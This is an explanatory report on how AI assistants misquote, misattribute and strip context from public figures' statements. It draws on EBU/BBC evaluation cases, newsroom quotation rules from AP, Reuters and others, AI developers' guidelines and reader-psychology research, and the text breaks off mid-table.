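# How AI models quote public figures: misquotation, lost context and ways to prevent them

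## What faithful quotation requires and how it fails

Quotation is the repetition of someone else's words with credit to that person. Journalism, history, law and political argument all rely on it, and readers usually assume that words in quotation marks are exact and correctly attributed. The same standard applies when AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot quote a president or a minister. These assistants can invent a statement, or they can distort a real one by changing its wording, attributing it to someone else, losing its date or leaving out the surrounding sentences that gave it its meaning. Distortion is often harder to notice than invention, and correcting it takes different work.

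A reporter can give a speaker's words as a direct quotation, a partial quotation, an indirect quotation or a paraphrase, and one sentence by Justin Trudeau illustrates all four. On 4 March 2025 Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, responded to new American tariffs at a press conference in Ottawa. In Global News' *Read the transcript of Justin Trudeau's response to Trump's tariffs*, he addresses Donald Trump by first name and agrees with the Wall Street Journal that, though Trump may be "a very smart guy", the tariffs are "a very dumb thing to do". A direct quotation presents words like these, usually in quotation marks, as exactly what he said. A partial quotation does so only for a fragment inside the reporter's own sentence (Trudeau called the tariffs "dumb"), and the reporter is responsible for the rest. An indirect quotation (Trudeau said that the tariffs were a very dumb thing to do)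 has no quotation marks and adjusts the grammar but stays close to his wording. A paraphrase (Trudeau condemned the tariffs as foolish) gives the meaning in the reporter's own words. Neither an indirect quotation nor a paraphrase is presented as exact wording, so the difference between them matters much less than whether words are in quotation marks.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist, 2025) sets out what AI assistants must do when they quote someone directly. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, published the guide. Under the guide, a direct quotation, full or partial, must give the exact words in the same order, name the right person or organisation, and be recognisable as verbatim. The guide sets this standard because a verbatim quotation can bring legal liability and people expect it to be much more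 exact than a paraphrase.

A paraphrase must also preserve the source's meaning. ChatGPT's answer to the Spanish broadcaster RTVE described the French politician Jordan Bardella as lacking "experience", but the source suggested that he lacked "preparation". RTVE's evaluator thought the difference very relevant, and it is, because a young politician can prepare but needs time to gain experience.

### The record behind a quotation

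A reported statement has several parts, any of which can be lost while the others survive. They include the words, the date, the occasion and the speaker, along with the description that tells readers why this person's view matters or why they should discount it. For example, Trudeau spoke hours after the tariffs took effect, and according to ABS-CBN's *Trudeau tells Trump that tariffs are 'very dumb,' says Canada striking back*, his party was about to choose his successor.

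The record also includes the question, if there was one. Trudeau was making a statement, so there was no question to record, but an interview answer may depend on the question for much of its meaning ("yes, entirely" is useless without it). The surrounding passage matters for the same reason. The record also includes the speaker's stance, which is whether they were asserting something, joking, supposing it for the sake of argument, or repeating someone else. Trudeau was endorsing the judgement of a newspaper he had just said he does not usually agree with.

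Most of the examples below come from the study behind the toolkit, the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 public broadcasters evaluated answers that free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and the AI search service Perplexity gave in May and June 2025. Newer models have since replaced those, so the examples illustrate kinds of error but are weak evidence of how often current assistants make them.

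Yezza and colleagues sort failures in direct quotation into four categories. Three other failures should be added because they damage a statement just as much, and the toolkit either lists them elsewhere or omits them.

| Failure | What happens | Part of the record it damages | Place in the toolkit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated quotation | A direct quotation has no real statement behind it | There is no record | Own category |
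| Altered quotation | The words in quotation marks only partly match what the person said | Words | Own category |
| Misattribution | Real words go to the wrong speaker, or the answer describes the speaker misleadingly | Speaker | Own category |
| Unmarked quotation | Verbatim words appear with no clear sign that they are verbatim | The boundary between the speaker's words and the assistant's | Own category |
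| Dropped attribution | The answer states as fact what a source reported as someone's claim | Speaker and stance | Under failure to signpost opinion |
| Lost date | An old statement appears as if it were current, or merges with later ones | Date and occasion | Nearest: out-of-date information, wrong chronology, out-of-date sources |
| Context-stripping, or contextomy | Real words appear without the surroundings needed to understand them, so their meaning changes | Question, surrounding passage, stance | Nearest: omission of material detail |

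Yezza and colleagues' list of tests for direct quotations has a real gap because it doesn't include loss of context. Suppose an assistant wrote that Trudeau, in his speech on the tariffs, told Trump "you're a very smart guy". The words, speaker, date and placement of the quotation marks are all correct, so the sentence passes every test on the list, but it turns a rebuke into a compliment. Yezza and colleagues don't claim that the list is complete, and their rule that an answer must not omit material detail would probably cover this case. But an evaluator would have to think of applying that rule to a quotation that looks perfect.

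An assistant can drop both the date of a statement and how certain its source was. When people asked how many had died in the 2025 Myanmar earthquake, several assistants cited a figure of 10,000 to 100,000 from the United States Geological Survey. Perplexity, answering the Italian broadcaster Rai, added that the figures had not been officially confirmed, but left out that they were an estimate from the immediate aftermath, not a count of the dead. According to the EBU study, RTVE would have preferred the answer to say that the agency's model put a 35% probability on a toll in that range. The Finnish broadcaster Yle observed more broadly that assistants often combined information from articles of different dates into one misleading account.

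AI models also mishandle jokes. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini took a line from a satirical radio segment, reworded it, added "non, non" to the end, and presented the result as evidence. Leaving out that the line was a joke did more harm than changing the words, since an exact quotation presented the same way would have misled readers nearly as badly.

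### Three cases

Radio-Canada, the French-language public broadcaster, asked ChatGPT whether Trump was starting a trade war. ChatGPT answered that Trudeau had described the measures as a "stupid trade war". The evaluator objected that Trudeau's phrase was "a very stupid thing to do", and suggested that the error arose because several outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war, with only the adjective in quotation marks.

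English-language coverage from the day shows how small a change could produce the misquotation. The Canadian Press' *Trudeau says the U.S. launched a 'very dumb' trade war* (2025) has the partial quotation in its headline and the full phrase in its text. PBS's headline, *Trudeau slams Trump for starting very dumb trade war with Canada*, also joins "very dumb" to "trade war", but the story quotes the sentence correctly. Neither outlet did anything wrong, since Trudeau did say that the United States had launched a trade war and did call the tariffs dumb. But moving the closing quotation mark in the Canadian Press headline two words to the right would make the reporter's noun part of Trudeau's quotation. Nobody can show that ChatGPT's error arose this way, since it gave no source for the quotation, but Radio-Canada's account fits the coverage.

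Yezza and colleagues say that the change alters the tone in a way that could mislead. The gist survives fairly well, though, and the omission of the newspaper seems a more serious problem. The Hill's *Trudeau* traces his remark to a Journal editorial about the "dumbest tariff plunge", and in late January, ABS-CBN reported, the Journal had already written of "the dumbest trade war in history". The phrase that ChatGPT attributed to Trudeau is closer to the Journal's words than to his own.

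The correction of the altered quotation may itself be slightly altered. The transcript has "dumb", and "stupid" appears nowhere in it. The most likely explanation is translation. Radio-Canada works in French, and the EBU study translated evaluators' comments into English where necessary, so Trudeau's English may have been translated into French and back.

In the second case, ChatGPT got the words right but the speaker wrong. When the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT asked about the minerals deal between Ukraine and the United States, ChatGPT quoted President Volodymyr Zelensky calling it "balanced and fair". Yulia Svyrydenko, then the economy minister, had said this, and the article that ChatGPT cited credited her. The error matters even though both served in the same government, because Svyrydenko had something at stake. Ukrinform's *Ukraine manages to make minerals deal balanced, equitable* reports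 that, at a briefing before parliament voted on the deal, she presented its balance as something the Ukrainian negotiators had achieved. Readers can discount a minister's praise for her own side's negotiating, but the same words from the president sound like the verdict of the head of state.

AI models can also quote the right person but label them wrongly. When the BBC asked why Zelensky does not wear suits, Perplexity quoted a "commentator" who was in fact a cousin of JD Vance, the US vice president. Models can also credit a claim to the outlet that reported it instead of the person who made it. Copilot credited the German broadcaster ZDF with an analysis linking climate change to the risk of forest fires around Los Angeles, but the claim came from Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London.

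The third case involves no quotation marks. When Czech Radio asked Copilot what NATO does, Copilot stated as fact that membership provides "the best security guarantees in modern history". Its source was an interview with the politician Alexandr Vondra. The evaluator wrote that Copilot "takes quotes from the interviewee and transforms them into facts" and called the whole text highly misleading. Because Vondra's view is respectable and widely shared, nothing in the sentence prompts a reader to ask whose view it is. Yezza and colleagues, who allow for overlap between types of error, do not print his original words, so Copilot may have quoted him without quotation marks as well as dropping the attribution.

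Copilot presented the White House's account of how it had calculated its tariffs as undisputed, but Radio-Canada's evaluator pointed out that several economists had refuted it.

### Why misquotation differs from invention

A reader who doubts a quotation will usually search for it. If an assistant invented the statement, the search may well turn up nothing, which warns the reader. If the assistant altered a real statement, the search turns up the right speaker saying something similar on the right day. Anyone who checked "stupid trade war" would have found headlines about Trudeau and a very dumb trade war, and would probably have stopped there. Misattributed quotations are even harder to catch, because the search turns up the exact words the assistant gave and the reader has to notice the name beside them.

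The two errors also call for different replies. A politician can answer an invented quotation with "I never said that", but Trudeau could hardly say so here. He would have to explain that he called the tariffs dumb, that he was citing a newspaper, and that the reporters supplied the noun. That explanation is correct but sounds like quibbling. When a quotation is stripped of its context, the person did say the words, so a denial would be false and the only answer is to provide the rest of the passage.

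Misquotation is harder to suspect than invention but easier to prove, provided that a reliable source text exists and somebody checks it. Comparing the quotation with the source shows what was changed. Invention is harder to prove because no search can establish that nobody ever said the words. When Gemini told ZDF that people describe Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, as "Putin's bridgehead in the EU", the evaluators could report only that the phrase was missing from the cited source and appeared to be a fabrication.

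A single answer can contain both altered quotations and apparently invented ones. Perplexity gave the BBC a list of "Key Quotes" on the refuse workers' strike in Birmingham. The BBC could not find any match for one attributed to a city council spokesperson. Perplexity had also replaced nearly every expressive word in a sentence from Sharon Graham, general secretary of the Unite union: "can't afford" became "cannot withstand", "savage pay cuts" became "drastic pay reductions", and "no mitigation" became "without any compensation". A reader who looked up Graham's remark and found something similar might have trusted the council quotation too, without good reason.

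### Borderline cases

Graham's sentence also shows that "altered" has no clear lower limit. Seven of the fourteen words Perplexity attributed to her appear in her real sentence, in the same order. Yezza and colleagues require only a partial match and set no threshold. A loose enough rendering of a real remark becomes a new sentence on the same theme, and two careful evaluators could disagree about where that happens. The more useful test is probably whether one can identify the particular statement that the quotation distorts, as one can for Graham.

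A small edit to a quotation can do more harm than a large one. Perplexity quoted a European Parliament statement about Türkiye that ended by saying the criteria for EU membership "are not up for negotiation", but changed those words to "remain unmet". Much of the sentence was intact, but the edit turned a statement of principle into a finding against a country. The answer also omitted the Parliament's name. US law distinguishes alterations that materially change the meaning from those that don't. Under the toolkit's stricter and simpler rule, quotation marks are wrong whenever the words differ from the source.

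That rule is hard to apply to translations, where none of the words can match. The EBU study itself translates Gemini's French version of the Radio France joke in two ways, once as a Nazi "hello" and once as a Nazi "salute", and both are defensible. Readers can expect only that a competent translator would accept a translated quotation, and they can hold it to that standard only if the answer labels it as a translation.

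A model can also misquote someone by joining words from separate sentences. In Ukrinform's report, Svyrydenko calls the agreement "balanced" in one sentence and "equitable" in the next, and the agency puts the two adjectives together in its headline, without quotation marks. A model that combined them into a single quotation, "balanced and equitable", would be quoting a phrase she did not say in that passage, even though it had invented no words and kept her meaning.

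A quotation can also be wrong because its source is wrong. One part of the toolkit requires the words used in the cited source, and another requires the words the person said. These are usually the same, but if a newspaper has misquoted someone, an assistant that copies the newspaper exactly meets the first requirement and fails the second. For a public figure's statement, the recording or official transcript should take precedence, and an assistant that has only the newspaper can at least say so.

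### How a language model produces a quotation

These assistants run on large language models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far, and the system picks one, often with some randomness. An opening quotation mark makes text that sounds like speech more likely to follow, but it does not switch the model into a copying mode.

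When a model answers from memory, it has no stored transcript to consult. Training adjusts billions of numerical parameters, and each text leaves only a small influence on them. Passages that recur thousands of times in the training data, such as famous lines from inaugural addresses, often come out word for word. A remark from a press conference, however, may appear in the data as a full quotation, a headline fragment, several paraphrases and a translation or two. These versions push towards slightly different wordings, and the most probable continuation can be a blend that nobody said. The model could instead say that it doesn't know the exact words, but OpenAI researchers cited in the EBU study argue that training and evaluation reward guessing over acknowledging uncertainty. Their argument concerns answers in general and seems to apply to half-remembered quotations.

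Models can still misquote people when they use retrieval, in which the system first fetches documents and gives them to the model. The exact words may then be available to copy, and models often copy accurately. But they still choose each token by probability, usually while condensing or translating several documents, so they can replace a word with a synonym. They can also attribute a quotation to the wrong person. Zelensky's name occurs far more often than Svyrydenko's in writing about Ukraine, which may be why her words were attributed to him. Both her remark and Graham's were correct in the articles that the assistants cited. This is good evidence that a citation does not guarantee an accurate quotation, but weaker evidence about which step failed, because a link under an answer does not prove that the model had the relevant passage when it wrote.

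Even an exact quotation can lack context, because search tools often give the model excerpts instead of whole articles. If the excerpt of Trudeau's speech begins at "even though you're a very smart guy", it omits his attribution of the remark to the Wall Street Journal, and the model can't recover that from the excerpt.

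## What newsrooms and AI developers require of a quotation

Reporters also have to work from excerpts, hurried notes and other people's translations, and news organisations have written rules about what reporters may put inside quotation marks. These organisations all want the words to be accurate, but they disagree about whether a reporter may fix a slip of grammar. As a result, an AI model that retrieves two honest reports of one speech may find the same sentence quoted differently in each.

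### What reporters may change

Many journalists outside the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, follow its rules. Poynter (2026), an institute that trains journalists, calls the AP Stylebook "the lingua franca of written journalism". In its statement of news values, AP (2024) requires quotations to be "accurate and precise". According to Writing Explained's *AP Style Quotations in the News*, the stylebook forbids reporters to alter a quotation, even to fix minor grammar. They may replace a slip of the tongue with an ellipsis, but only with extreme caution. If they doubt a quotation, they should leave it out or ask the speaker to clarify. PR Daily's *How to use the ellipsis in AP style* adds that ellipses should be rare, appear only in the middle of a quotation and not change its meaning. AP recommends a paraphrase when a quotation is ungrammatical or muddled.

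Reuters' *Standards & Values* calls quotes "sacrosanct" but lets reporters change them slightly more. They may delete a redundant word or clause if the sense stays the same, and Reuters doesn't mention marking the cut. It also says correcting a grammatical error "may be valid", but rewording a whole phrase is not. Allowing grammatical corrections fits poorly with its ban, a few lines earlier, on any change except a deletion.

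The Canadian Press has been more relaxed. STU Writing Centre's *Using Sources in Journalism*, a university handout adapted from the agency's 2013 stylebook, allows reporters to correct slips of grammar, drop fillers such as "um" and fix typing errors in emails. But it requires a reporter who didn't record the words to paraphrase them rather than try to reconstruct them from memory.

The New York Times' policy is closer to AP's. Its handbook, *Ethical Journalism*, refers staff to the 1999 Newsroom Integrity Statement for basic practices. Under that statement, reporters do not clean up quotations. They can leave out an "um" or a false start, but if the grammar is unsuitable, they remove the quotation marks and paraphrase.

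Other codes are much less detailed. Under the 2014 code of the Society of Professional Journalists, an American association, journalists should provide context, identify sources clearly and never deliberately distort facts. The code has no rule on grammar, ellipses or brackets. The BBC's Editorial Guidelines forbid staff to knowingly mislead audiences or present invented material as fact, which rules out a fabricated quotation but hardly a corrected verb. The BBC is stricter with AI assistants, since the toolkit it published with the EBU requires exact words in the same order. Broadcasters usually edit recordings, so their rules tend to concern how recordings are cut. *Handle Quotations with Care*, a memo from the American public broadcaster PBS, requires edited material to remain "faithful in tone and substance" to what happened.

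Journalists and academics differ on using brackets in quotations. English for Journalists' *Taking out, putting in*, a guide from the City University of New York, advises against explanations in brackets because they put the reporter's interpretation among the speaker's words. It recommends a paraphrase or a partial quotation instead. AP, however, discourages fragments. According to Writing Explained, reporters should use the full quotation when it is clear and concise. Otherwise they should paraphrase, quoting only sensitive or controversial passages that readers need to recognise as the speaker's own. Trudeau's "very dumb" would be one such passage.

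Reuters has the most useful rules on translation. It tells reporters to translate idiomatically, match the tone of the original, and beware of translating a quotation in a foreign newspaper back into the speaker's language. If a French politician talks to an American newspaper, Reuters considers a French version made from the printed English almost certain to be wrong. It advises fewer quotes and more reported speech in such cases. Radio-Canada's evaluator may have translated Trudeau's remark back in this way when correcting ChatGPT's version.

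None of these organisations says much about dating a remark. Reuters requires reporters always to give "the context or circumstances of the quote", and AP wants stories to describe the setting where it is relevant, such as a press conference or a phone call. These details would normally include a date. A news story usually reports something said that day or the day before and shows its publication date, but an AI assistant may repeat the same remark two years later.

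### Verbatim or tidied

The best argument for strict quotation is that readers take words in quotation marks to be exact, so a reporter who improves them misinforms readers even if the speaker is grateful. In the Los Angeles Times' *Wide Respect for Sanctity of the Spoken Word*, the sportswriter Leonard Koppett recalls reporters telling him that the baseball manager Leo Durocher had really said of Mel Ott, "He's a nice guy, and he's in last place." In print this became "nice guys finish last", a seemingly minor edit that turned a remark about one man into a general claim about life. Durocher adopted the line as his own, but his approval doesn't tell readers what he originally said.

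It is also hard to tidy quotes consistently from one speaker to another. In the Canadian Journalism Foundation's *Cleaning quotes*, a former Canadian Press correspondent in Newfoundland describes struggling with how to quote speakers whose grammar revealed their schooling. A reporter who corrects the premier's slips needs a reason not to correct a fisherman's.

Defenders of tidying reply that nobody quotes verbatim. Poynter (2015) recommends asking a reporter who claims to do so whether every "like" and "you know" goes into the story, and whether the mayor's "gonna" ever becomes "going to". The objection applies even to AP, which generally tells reporters not to use spellings like "gonna". What counts as "exact" therefore always depends on a convention, and the conventions differ.

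They also argue that altering quotations is kind, since ordinary speech looks worse in print than it sounded. According to News Literacy Matters' *Should a journalist use direct quotations with someone whose English is poor* (2019), major American newspapers discourage quoting "broken" English at length to avoid embarrassing people. But the remedies it lists are paraphrase, partial quotation and, in extreme cases, a labelled translation. These all spare the speaker without changing any words inside quotation marks, so kindness isn't much of a reason to alter quotations.

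Textbook authors disagree about whether reporters may change quotations. In a survey of textbooks from NC State, one author thinks reporters have to clean up quotations because people don't speak concisely, and another would correct grammar only for people unused to journalists. A third would allow changes if the person quoted would recognise the errors in print.

For public figures, the case for quoting word for word is stronger than the case for tidying. Premiers and presidents are used to journalists, and voters judge them partly by how they speak. Recordings have also made tidying riskier, because anyone can compare the printed words with the video. According to the Los Angeles Times article, the tape recorder made newspaper quotations more precise and also more vulgar. The New York Times, for example, gave up its long-standing ban on four-letter words when it quoted the Watergate tapes.

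The case against tidying quotations is even stronger for AI models. Light tidying is safe only if whoever does it can tell harmless changes from harmful ones. Perplexity replaced nearly every expressive word in Sharon Graham's sentence, which suggests that models are poor at limiting themselves to harmless changes.

### One remark under several rules

In an invented example, a reporter asks a transport minister on 3 June whether an old bridge will close. She answers, "Um, the repairs was late, you know, but nobody's gonna close it this year."

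| Rule | What a reporter could print |
|---|---|
| Full transcript | "Um, the repairs was late, you know, but nobody's gonna close it this year." |
| AP | The minister said the repairs had been late, "but nobody's going to close it this year." |
| New York Times | Much the same as AP |
| Reuters | "The repairs were late, but nobody's gonna close it this year," the minister said. |
| Canadian Press (2013), with a recording | The same as Reuters |
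| Canadian Press (2013), without a recording | The minister said the repairs had been late but the bridge would stay open this year. |
| Society of Professional Journalists | Any of these, provided the context is there |
| BBC | Any of these would probably do in text; a broadcaster could play the clip |
| BBC/EBU toolkit, for an AI assistant | The words exactly as they stand in the source it cites |

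These versions are interpretations of the rules, and an editor at any of the organisations might choose differently. Reuters, for example, would probably prefer to paraphrase the first half. Still, the AP and Reuters versions differ inside the quotation marks, though neither reporter did anything wrong. An assistant that found both would have to pick one and cite it, or check the recording. If it merged them, it could produce a sentence that neither the minister nor any newspaper had used.

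A shorter version, "nobody's gonna close it", contains only her words in their original order, but it still breaks the AP and Reuters rules because cutting "this year" makes a limited assurance sound permanent. Even the full sentence misleads if an assistant repeats it the following January without the date.

### Quotations from AI tools

Newsroom rules on AI mostly concern text that a tool writes, but a person writing a story can also get a quotation from a tool. In 2026, The New York Times published an editor's note about a story that had presented an AI tool's summary of the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre's views as his own words. In the note, which CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026) reproduces, the Times said that the reporter should have checked what the tool returned.

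That May the Times also reminded freelancers of a much stricter rule, which bars them from submitting anything that generative AI has produced, modified or enhanced, or that anyone has entered into such a tool. A freelancer who asked a chatbot to tidy an interview transcript would apparently break this rule. A spokesperson told CJR that the reminder was unrelated to recent events. The paper's Canada bureau chief, who is not a freelancer, wrote the story with the false quotation.

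AP told its journalists in 2023 to treat the output of generative AI as unvetted source material. Reuters has a similar general rule for online reporting, that reporters should use nothing unless they can verify where it came from. This is probably the most practical approach for quotations, because an assistant can point a reporter to a speech and the reporter can then quote from the speech.

Human review is weaker protection if the reviewer reads only the finished text. McClatchy, an American newspaper chain, has an AI tool that rewrites staff stories for different audiences, and its policy requires the original reporters to review the new versions. CJR reports that reviewers still missed a sentence that mixed up the experiences of different people. A misquotation can be just as hard to spot, since it may be fluent and close to what the person would say.

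### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The version of 29 October 2026, announced in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, groups the guidance under five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the two that bear on quotation: honesty and transparency, which means giving a true account of the model's knowledge, actions and doubts, and care, which includes following relevant professional norms and doing work people can rely on.

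The honesty value implies a fairly good rule for quotation. Quotation marks signal certainty about wording, so a model that only partly remembers a remark should leave them out. The appeal to professional norms could also bring in newsroom practice, but it wouldn't settle whether a model should follow AP or the Canadian Press when a speaker makes a grammatical mistake.

In August 2026, OpenAI clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises (*Model Release Notes*, 2026). That matters when a user asks why Zelensky called the minerals deal "balanced and fair", since the words were Svyrydenko's. An earlier version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gave "sharing inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person" as an example of an execution error, and a damaging misquotation would fit that description. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026)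 that the October version no longer treats execution errors as a separate category of risk.

Some passages mention quoted text or context but don't address how to quote public figures. The 2025 version tells models to give quoted text no authority so that they don't obey commands hidden in a document. The October version's new subsection, "consider context carefully", concerns the user's own conversations and memories.

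The Spec appears not to cover quotation itself. Newsroom America's summary of the values doesn't mention exact wording or credit to a speaker, and none of the sixteen headings in Mowshowitz's review concerns either. OpenAI has also retired most of its detailed style guidance. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and teach little about difficult cases, which are common in quotation. For example, an interview may be translated, or two newspapers may print the same remark differently. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out that OpenAI also concedes its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

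A newsroom could fill the gap by instructing its assistant to quote only text it has retrieved, though the model might not always comply. Under the Spec's chain of command, which Mowshowitz considers fundamentally unchanged, models should obey the developer who builds a product on them unless OpenAI's own rules forbid it.

Anthropic published its constitution for Claude in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's rules of action. Under the constitution, Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone, including by creating false impressions on purpose through technically true statements or selective framing. This rule comes closer to covering context-stripping than any of the toolkit's tests for direct quotations. If Claude deliberately reported only that Trudeau told Trump "you're a very smart guy", the answer would break the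 rule even though the quotation was accurate.

Most misquotation is accidental. A model that substitutes a synonym isn't trying to deceive anyone, so the requirement in Anthropic's constitution that Claude acknowledge uncertainty probably matters more here than the ban on lying. The constitution also says that when Claude helps a journalist, it should source and fact-check as an exemplary journalist would. It has no rule on quotation marks, altered wording or how to credit a speaker. Its honesty rules cover sincere assertions, so a parody speech that a user requests is not a lie, even though someone could later pass off a line from it as real.

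### Which newsroom rules carry over

The Canadian Press rule against quoting from memory is the newsroom rule that applies best to AI models. A model that answers without retrieval is like a reporter with no recording, and should paraphrase. It may get a famous line right, but it may not be able to identify which lines it has right. Paraphrasing an awkward sentence instead of repairing it also suits a model, which can paraphrase instantly and doesn't need quotations to make a story livelier.

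Reuters' advice on translation may be easier for a model to follow than for a reporter. A model can read many languages, so it can search for the original interview before translating a quotation back. If it can't find the original, it can use reported speech, as Reuters suggests.

Newsroom rules that depend on a recording apply only partly to AI models. Public figures leave far more official transcripts and video than private citizens do, and a model with retrieval can often find these records. But a newspaper that publishes an exclusive interview may hold the only recording. An assistant can then offer only what the newspaper printed and should name the newspaper, just as Reuters requires its journalists to credit a rival.

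Other rules depend on access to people. AP reporters who doubt a quotation can ask the speaker or drop it. Reuters reporters may check a quotation with their sources, provided they don't let them rewrite it to their own advantage. A chat assistant that has to answer within seconds can't contact the speaker, so it can only drop a quotation it doubts. If it has only a transcript, it also can't follow Reuters' instruction to describe a smile or a wink. Reuters reporters also take hard cases to a senior colleague. Software could do part of that colleague's job by comparing the quotation with the original, but this won't show whether the quotation was selected fairly.

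Of all newsroom practices, corrections are the hardest to apply to AI assistants. Reuters promises to fix errors promptly and openly, and a newspaper can attach a correction to a story where later readers will see it. An assistant's misquotation usually appears in one person's conversation, and that person will probably never hear about the error even if the company fixes the fault the next day. An assistant therefore needs to check its quotations before it answers.

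## How altered and out-of-context quotations affect readers

A misquotation may still influence readers after they see a correction. In *Contextomy: The Art of Quoting Out of Context* (2005), the communication researcher Matthew McGlone concluded that readers of a quotation taken out of context form a false impression of what the speaker meant. That impression can distort how they interpret the words even when they later see them in their original context.

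In his 1963 speech in Washington, Martin Luther King hoped that people would judge his children by "the content of their character". Opponents of affirmative action often quote the line, although King supported special help for Black Americans to make up for past discrimination. Someone who first sees the line used as an argument against such help may still interpret it that way when reading the whole speech, even though King also says in the speech that America has given its Black citizens a bad cheque.

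Psychologists have found something similar with corrections in general. People often keep relying on a claim after learning that it was false, which is called the continued influence effect. How much of the false impression survives probably depends on how plainly the context contradicts the excerpt. A reader who had seen only Trudeau's "you're a very smart guy" would surely change their mind after reading "a very dumb thing to do", which comes a moment later. King never mentions affirmative action in his speech, so reading the rest of it wouldn't force anyone to reconsider.

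If McGlone is right, a link to the full transcript below an AI answer is a weak remedy, because readers see the excerpt before the context, if they see the context at all. An assistant would do better to put the necessary context before the quotation or in the same sentence.

### What quotation marks do to belief

Direct quotation can persuade readers more than a paraphrase of the same information. Gibson and Zillmann's *The Impact of Quotation in News Reports on Issue Perception* (1993) gave participants news reports about amusement park safety. Some reports directly quoted people who thought the parks unsafe, some paraphrased the same information, and some had no testimony. Participants who got the direct quotations judged parks in general to be less safe than the other two groups did. This happened only with the printed report, not the radio version. Most people read AI answers on a screen,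 so the print result is more relevant, though it may not hold for assistants that talk.

This experiment is useful because it compared quotations with indirect testimony, changing only the form of the information. But all the testimony was on one side, and few people have firm opinions about amusement parks. A quotation from a president whom readers already love or hate might sway them much less.

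Readers also find stories with quotations more credible. Sundar (1998), in *Effect of Source Attribution on Perception of Online News Stories*, had 48 people read six stories on a website, three with quotations and three without any source attribution. They rated the stories with quotations significantly higher in credibility and quality, but didn't like them more or think them more newsworthy. This is weaker evidence about quotation marks themselves, because the stories without quotations also lacked sources. Readers may have been responding to the source, which a paraphrase can also name.

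Neither experiment used false quotations, but readers can't tell from the page whether a quotation is accurate, so an altered one presumably persuades about as well as a real one. When Perplexity rewrote Sharon Graham's sentence and kept the quotation marks, it gave its own wording any added credibility of a direct quotation. These results also give developers an incentive to let assistants quote when they are unsure of the wording. An assistant that paraphrases in those cases, as the best newsroom rules suggest, may seem less credible to users than one that quotes freely and gets some quotations wrong.

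### Whether readers expect exact words

People expect less word-for-word accuracy from quotations in conversation than in print. *Reproduction and Demonstration in Quotations* (Wade and Clark, 1993) argues that speakers who quote someone are usually showing selected aspects of what that person said, such as the attitude or tone, rather than trying to reproduce every word. For example, someone who reports that the boss "was like, absolutely no way" isn't claiming that the boss used those words.

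A chat assistant's answer is part of a conversation, but it looks much like a news article, with tidy text, quotation marks and links. The BBC and EBU toolkit assumes that users expect quotations to be exact. That is probably right when an answer about the news quotes a named politician, but it is less obvious when a user asks for a quick, funny account of a parliamentary debate.

Readers who heard the original remark remember its wording better than many psychologists have assumed, but not well enough to protect them against altered quotations. *Incidental verbatim memory for language* (Gurevich, Johnson and Goldberg, 2010) challenged the common belief that people retain almost no exact wording unless they expect a test or the words are emotionally charged. Participants reliably recognised wording that nobody had told them to memorise.

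In one experiment in Siegel, Zehr and colleagues' *The Verbatim Access Effect* (2018), a third of participants had forgotten the exact statement they were asked to recall. They typically replaced it with its implicature, which is what a remark suggests without stating it. For example, if a minister says that some of the bridges are safe, many listeners will infer that others aren't, and may later remember the minister saying so.

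Some altered quotations replace what a speaker said with what the speaker seemed to imply. When the European Parliament said that the criteria for Türkiye's membership "are not up for negotiation", it perhaps implied that Türkiye had yet to meet them, and Perplexity misquoted it as saying that the criteria "remain unmet". A reader who half remembered the real statement might find the false one familiar. This is only a guess about one case, but it suggests that alterations are hardest to notice when they state what the audience had already inferred.

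Siegel and colleagues also found that people who could see the exact words were less likely to endorse what those words implied. The wording reminded forgetful participants of the literal meaning, and so biased them towards it when they interpreted the earlier conversation. This complicates the case for verbatim quotation. If a politician answers a hostile question with a careful non-denial, an assistant that prints only the answer may lead readers to take it more literally than the people in the room did. Printing the question too would probably help.

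### Altered against invented quotations

None of these experiments compares altered quotations with wholly invented ones. McGlone studied real words taken out of context, and Gibson and Zillmann varied the form of the testimony. Dumitrescu and Ross (2020), in *Embedding, Quoting or Paraphrasing?*, come closer to the subject of public figures with two survey experiments on politicians' tweets in news articles, but they studied how journalists present a statement, not whether it is accurate.

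A direct comparison of different kinds of false quotation would probably find no difference in their effects at first, because a reader who sees one sentence in quotation marks can't tell which kind it is. A difference should appear once the reader checks the quotation or sees a correction. When an altered quotation is corrected, the reader has to keep part of the claim and drop the rest, and the part they keep may continue to support the wrong impression.

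Gibson and Zillmann's *Effects of Citation in Exemplifying Testimony on Issue Perception* (1998) presented two sides of an issue and independently varied whether each side's testimony was quoted or paraphrased. Researchers could adapt this design by giving each side an accurate, altered or invented quotation, correcting the false ones, and measuring what readers believe a week later.

### What people say about errors in AI summaries

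Surveys record how people feel about errors or what they say they would do about them, but don't measure whether a false quotation changed their beliefs. The most detailed survey in this report is BBC and Ipsos' *Audience Use and Perceptions of AI Assistants for News* (2025). In May 2025, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 2,000 people in the UK aged 16 to 75. It also held online workshops in which 36 people discussed real AI summaries that contained errors.

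The research covered four types of error. None is exactly a misquotation, but most have a near equivalent.

| Error in the AI summary | Adults who said it would damage their trust in the summary | Nearest failure in quotation |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error, such as a wrong date | 84% | Lost date |
| Opinion presented as fact | 81% | Dropped attribution |
| Sourcing or attribution error | 76% | Misattribution, although the example given was a wrong news brand, not a wrong speaker |
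| Opinion that the AI introduced | 73% | An altered quotation that adds a judgement |

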